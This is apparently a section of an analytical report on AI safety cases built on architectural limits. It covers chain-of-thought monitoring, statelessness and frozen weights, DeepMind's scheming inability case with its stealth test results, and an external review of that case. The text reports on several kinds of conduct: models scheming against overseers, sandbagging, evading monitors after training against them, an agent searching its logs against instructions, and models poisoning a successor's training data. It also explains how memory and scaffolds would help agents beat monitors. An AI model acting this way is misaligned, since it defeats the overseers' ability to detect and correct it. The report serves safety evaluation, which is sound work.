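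A model that has to think out loud to do a task (necessity) differs from one that does so out of habit when it doesn't need to (propensity). Monitoring habitual reasoning can still catch misbehavior, but the model could drop the habit, so finding no misbehavior in what it writes is weak evidence that there is none.

Schulz turns the idea into a safety case with two parts. To show that a model can't escape from its server, a developer would first show that it can't do so without a chain of thought, and then that a monitor catches any reasoning about escape in the chain of thought. This works as long as the model can't do the dangerous reasoning without the monitor noticing. The chain of thought doesn't have to be complete or honest. It may include irrelevant remarks and leave out harmless work that the model does silently.

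The first part claims that the model can't do something, and it needs its own tests. A test overstates what the model can do without writing out its reasoning if the tester turns off the chain of thought but the model reasons in its reply to the user instead. Leaving out something that helps the model reason silently, such as filler tokens, makes the test understate this ability, as does a model that deliberately underperforms.

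The threshold for "sufficiently difficult" also changes as models improve. Korbak and colleagues foresaw that fewer tasks would require written reasoning as models became able to do more of it internally. GPT-6 Astra has an estimated time horizon of half an hour on competition mathematics without a chain of thought, which weakens the argument when plans are short but not when they are long. The argument's best current support is OpenAI's finding that Astra showed no sign of hiding its reasoning on tasks it can solve only by writing that reasoning out.

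A deployed system can also keep intermediate results outside the chain of thought. If a model writes a program, the program's variables can carry a long calculation that nobody sees unless the software logs them. A monitor can read the code, but that may not reveal what it will compute. Someone who relies on the necessity argument should therefore monitor tool calls, files and messages to other agents along with the chain of thought.

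The argument has two weaknesses outside line 3. First, Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the worst harms require difficult reasoning, especially once companies routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. A system that already controls a payment network does not need an elaborate plan to do damage. Second, readability can fail when a model is trained against a monitor. Schulz cites experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which models learned to evade a monitor completely after enough reinforcement learning against it. A safety case of this kind therefore has to cover how the developer trained the model as well as how many layers it has.

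### Aims without memory

The argument from statelessness is that a model that forgets everything after each session can't carry a plan into the next one. The strongest support for this argument is that lasting memory, unlike the decoding loop, is optional. A company can start every session from a clean copy of the system, with no notes or access to logs, which prevents the model from continuing a plan that depends on something it learned in an earlier session.

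If a model lacks memory only because the operator withholds it, a safety case can still rely on that lack, but it becomes an argument about the operator's controls rather than the model's capabilities. Its evidence has to show that those controls have no gaps. Ordinary logs can be a gap, since one agent searched its own session records despite instructions not to.

The agent's work can also be a gap in a safety argument that rests on its lack of memory, because the work persists between sessions. If an agent leaves a weakness in a company's code on Monday, Tuesday's session can still find it despite remembering nothing. Some of the outcomes that worry Balesni and colleagues need only one session. For example, a model that poisons its successor's training data doesn't have to remember having done so.

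A model's goals can also persist between sessions without any notes. Balesni and colleagues consider scheming most worrying when a model has the same goals in every interaction, probably because training stored them in the weights. Separate sessions would then start with the same goals and might independently reach the same decision, just as two friends who lose each other in a station may both go to the clock. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* cites a test of this ability by Mallen and colleagues, in which copies of a model in separate episodes have to coordinate on when to act against their overseers.

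Statelessness therefore rules out fewer plans than it seems to. It blocks plans that depend on information gathered in earlier sessions, but only if the operator has closed off every place where the model could store that information. A model can still follow a plan that it can work out afresh in each session.

### Frozen weights and new skills

A developer might argue that a model whose weights never change during use can't become more dangerous than it was when tested. The puzzle experiments by Lenton and colleagues support this argument, since only training the weights helped agents cope with unfamiliar rules.

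Freezing a model's weights preserves the abilities it already has, including any that tests missed. In the parity experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues, a model that appeared to be guessing was already producing correct step-by-step solutions about a quarter of the time. A better prompt or scaffold can bring out such an ability without changing the weights. Tools can also add abilities that the network never had, such as exact calculation over a million steps.

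Notes can also supply missing facts, which may be all a model needs to carry out some dangerous tasks. Clymer and colleagues imagine a system that can't develop biological weapons until it trains on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and infers the steps it was missing. Training changes the weights in their example, but an agent that saved the same conversations and searched them later might be able to infer some of the same steps.

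Finally, weights stay frozen only as long as nobody who has them trains the model further. Anyone can do that when the weights are public, so a safety case for such a model can't rely on frozen weights. If a company keeps the model on its own servers, the weights stay frozen until the next update, so the safety case has to expire then too.

### Self-knowledge and scheming

Balesni and colleagues define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. A scheming model has to recognize that someone with different goals oversees it, and then play along, evade the oversight or try to change it. A network with no part for monitoring itself might seem unable to do this. The best reason to think so is that a system that doesn't know it is under oversight can hardly plan around it.

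But this argument conflates two kinds of self-knowledge. A model needs access to its own internal state to detect a concept that a researcher inserted into its vectors, but it can learn that a person reviews every fifth action just by reading a settings file. Scheming mainly requires the second kind, usually called situational awareness. A model learns general facts about language models and how companies oversee them from its training data, and the details of its own situation from the prompt and files. No missing architectural feature rules out situational awareness, so developers have to test for it.

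### DeepMind's scheming inability case

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a safety case on such tests. They argue that a model could cause severe harm through scheming only if it had both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a highly skilled person. They reason that companies supervise their employees, and that this has stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company. The case therefore holds if a model lacks either ability.

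The tests covered seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, generally with 50 attempts at each challenge. The agents received explicit instructions to be stealthy or break rules, because the tests measure ability, not inclination. In the five stealth challenges, each agent had an official job and a secret goal, or an incentive to break rules, while a monitor watched its actions but could not read its chain of thought.

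| Stealth challenge | What the agent had to do | Best result | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover your tracks | Make the user miss a meeting and remove the evidence | 65 of 100 points | None |
| Decision sabotage | Get a person to choose the weaker job applicant without raising suspicion | 45% of trials | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
| Strategic rule breaking | Resolve support tickets faster by breaking rules between checks | 49% of the maximum score | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
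| Classifier evasion | Slip secret information past a fallible monitor that reads every email | 16% of trials | None |
| Oversight pattern | Work out which emails a perfect monitor skips | 35% of trials | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

A model passed a challenge if it did better than the top half of the people who tried it. No model passed more than two challenges. The safety case allows up to three, so it would hold even for an imaginary model that combined the best results of all seven models.

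The eleven situational awareness challenges placed an agent on a simulated Linux computer where it could edit its own settings. In one challenge, the agent had to write a long answer although its settings allowed only short ones. In another, it needed a database tool that had been switched off. The agents had to discover these obstacles themselves. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded in at least 20% of attempts. The safety case allows up to eight passes, and the best model, Deep Think, had three. Four of the challenges were never solved by any model.

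These are clear failures, but the tests did not push the models hard to show what they could do. The researchers tuned their prompts only for the Gemini models and reused them for the others. They did not fine-tune the models on the tasks, which Clymer and colleagues treat as a standard part of an inability argument, and they took no measures against sandbagging. The human comparison groups were also small, with only five people on two of the challenges. Phuong and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations and call the exact thresholds somewhat arbitrary.

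### The external review

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports on a review by six outsiders, who spent about a day a week on the case for three months. The paper praises the case's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish it. But the reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the network alone or the network with its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

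This ambiguity matters for line 3 because a reviewer who doesn't know what else is in the system can't check whether any of it supplies a missing function. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the test results moderately support the narrow claim that the models do poorly on these challenges, but only weakly support the claim that matters, that the models lack these abilities in actual use.

They also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2012, a faulty software release caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. In 2024, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Nobody was hiding anything in either case, but ordinary checks failed once in a place where a single failure was enough to cause the damage.

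Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show that a schemer could do the same on purpose and escape detection. But if the damage is immediate, a schemer may not need to escape detection afterwards. The incidents therefore suggest that how much stealth a schemer needs depends on what the system has access to, which DeepMind's case doesn't specify.

Barrett and colleagues also object that a safety case that relies on an assistant lacking situational awareness may stop being valid, because developers are working to increase that awareness to make assistants more useful. Barrett and colleagues recommend that such a case specify which observations would make it invalid.

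### The same tests with memory

The test results give some idea of what a better scaffold would change. Agents succeeded far more often when the researchers told them about the relevant settings. They could already act on this information but had mostly failed to look for it. One line about the settings in a notes file would give every later session the same advantage.

If software saved the method whenever any of the seven models solved an awareness challenge even once, and showed it to all later agents, seven of the eleven challenges would be passed. This half of the safety case would fail at nine. In one challenge, which is close to a direct test of emulated memory, the agent needed to know how it had responded to an earlier task and could find out only from its log files. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 73% of attempts and GPT-4o in 9%. A scaffold that automatically restored past responses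 would make the challenge trivial for both models.

Memory would help with stealth as well. In 35% of attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out which emails the monitor skipped. If five independent attempts shared their notes, the chance that at least one found the pattern would be about 89%, and the others could then reuse it. A written record of past penalties should also make the rule-breaking challenge easier, because that challenge required agents to learn from penalties over about 100 turns. The combined best results already include three stealth passes, so one more would invalidate the other half of the safety argument.

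The safety case fails only if both halves fail. Pooling results from different models also exaggerates what any one of them could do, and a saved trick helps only when the same situation recurs. DeepMind's conclusion may well have been right for the models of 2025, even with memory added. But the margin would then be one challenge in one half and two in the other, much smaller than the published scores suggest. Those scores also can't show that the conclusion holds for the far more capable models of late 2026.

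### Claims about the whole system

The simplest repair is to make the claim about the deployed system. Clymer and colleagues begin a safety case by defining the "macrosystem", which includes the models, the other software and the people who work with them. For a coding agent, that means listing the files it can write to, the logs it can read, the tools it can call, the other agents it can message and the longest run the software permits. A reviewer can then check line 3 item by item.

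The next step is to test the model with the best available substitutes for whatever it lacks. Balesni and colleagues recommend using state-of-the-art scaffolds, repeatedly finding and fixing the agent's mistakes, and fine-tuning on examples of correct behavior. Fine-tuning also makes sandbagging harder, but it can fail to reveal an ability if the examples use a method that doesn't suit the model. For example, a model that solves physics problems best by running simulations may look weaker after training on exact derivations, because the training discourages simulation.

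### How large a margin

Even a thorough test can only use the scaffolds that exist when it is run. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a finished model without expensive retraining, such as prompting, tools and scaffolds. They expressed each gain as the extra training compute needed to match it. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

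Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case with a buffer for capability gains from a year of expected progress in scaffolding and prompting, and from further training with more than 10% of the compute used in pretraining. Once actual gains exceed the buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

Results since then make it doubtful that one multiplier could fit every task. When software let GPT-5 call a model on pieces of a long list, its score on questions about pairs of entries rose from almost zero to more than half, but notes had no measurable effect on unfamiliar puzzles. We therefore can't tell from a near-zero score alone whether a model is far from an ability or lacks only a loop. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin on component tasks and easier versions. That would probably have revealed this risk for the long lists, since GPT-5 presumably had little trouble with single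 entries.

Setting a margin for the next model is even harder, and DeepMind's case is meant to cover a model's immediate successors as well. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in time horizons without a chain of thought would probably have exceeded any margin based on the earlier trend.

### Changes that void the case

A safety case that depends on a system lacking something should be withdrawn once the system gains it. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors keep monitoring a system after release and revoke its certificate if new evidence invalidates the argument. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, include a written procedure for revising the case when circumstances change, such as when new kinds of cyberattack appear. They point out that a company can't effectively withdraw a model once its weights are public, so a case for such a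 model needs more foresight from the start.

The changes that would void an argument from design follow from line 3. A case that relies on the agent's lack of memory would no longer hold if anyone added a notes tool, gave the agent access to its logs or retrained it on past sessions. A case that relies on readable reasoning would fail if the developer fed vectors back into the model, increased the number of loops or rewarded the model for a chain of thought that looks good to a monitor. Schulz's case would lose its basis altogether if another kind of system replaced models that reason in text.

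Outsiders can apply such a list only if they learn of the changes. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers who deploy an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought explain that decision in the system card. Redwood Research more specifically asks companies to report serial depth as a multiple of a public model's depth. A company could do that without revealing its design, but the figure would not show whether it had added memory or tools.

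Depth also can't replace a direct measurement of what people can read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring a chain of thought on whether a reader can follow it and whether it covers the reasoning needed for the answer. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends setting common standards for measuring monitorability and considering it in decisions about development and release. Feakins and colleagues want managers to weigh the risks of a new architecture before building it, when changing course is still easy.

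### What the EU's code of practice requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already includes several of these repairs. The code is voluntary, and companies may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission was due to begin enforcing the underlying rules on August 2, 2026.

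The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes what the relevant appendix of the code requires of companies that sign it. They must evaluate their most capable models with at least state-of-the-art methods for drawing out abilities, and these methods must match both the resources of likely misusers and the way the company expects people to use the model. The code gives scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and extra computing time as examples of what a company might adapt, so it doesn't prescribe any particular scaffold. METR (2025), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, based a safety framework on the code. The framework also calls for appropriate safety margins.

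The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to companies that provide models, not to AI systems as such. But its introductory principles state that risk assessments should include the system architecture, other software that may incorporate the model, and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as the company can reasonably foresee them. A provider may be unable to foresee that a bank will give its model a permanent memory two years later.

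The code also requires lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that the provider defines and justifies. Its examples include triggers based on computing time during use or on affordances, meaning what the system has the means to do. A provider could therefore decide that adding a memory tool or raising the number of loops triggers a fresh evaluation, but the code doesn't require these triggers.
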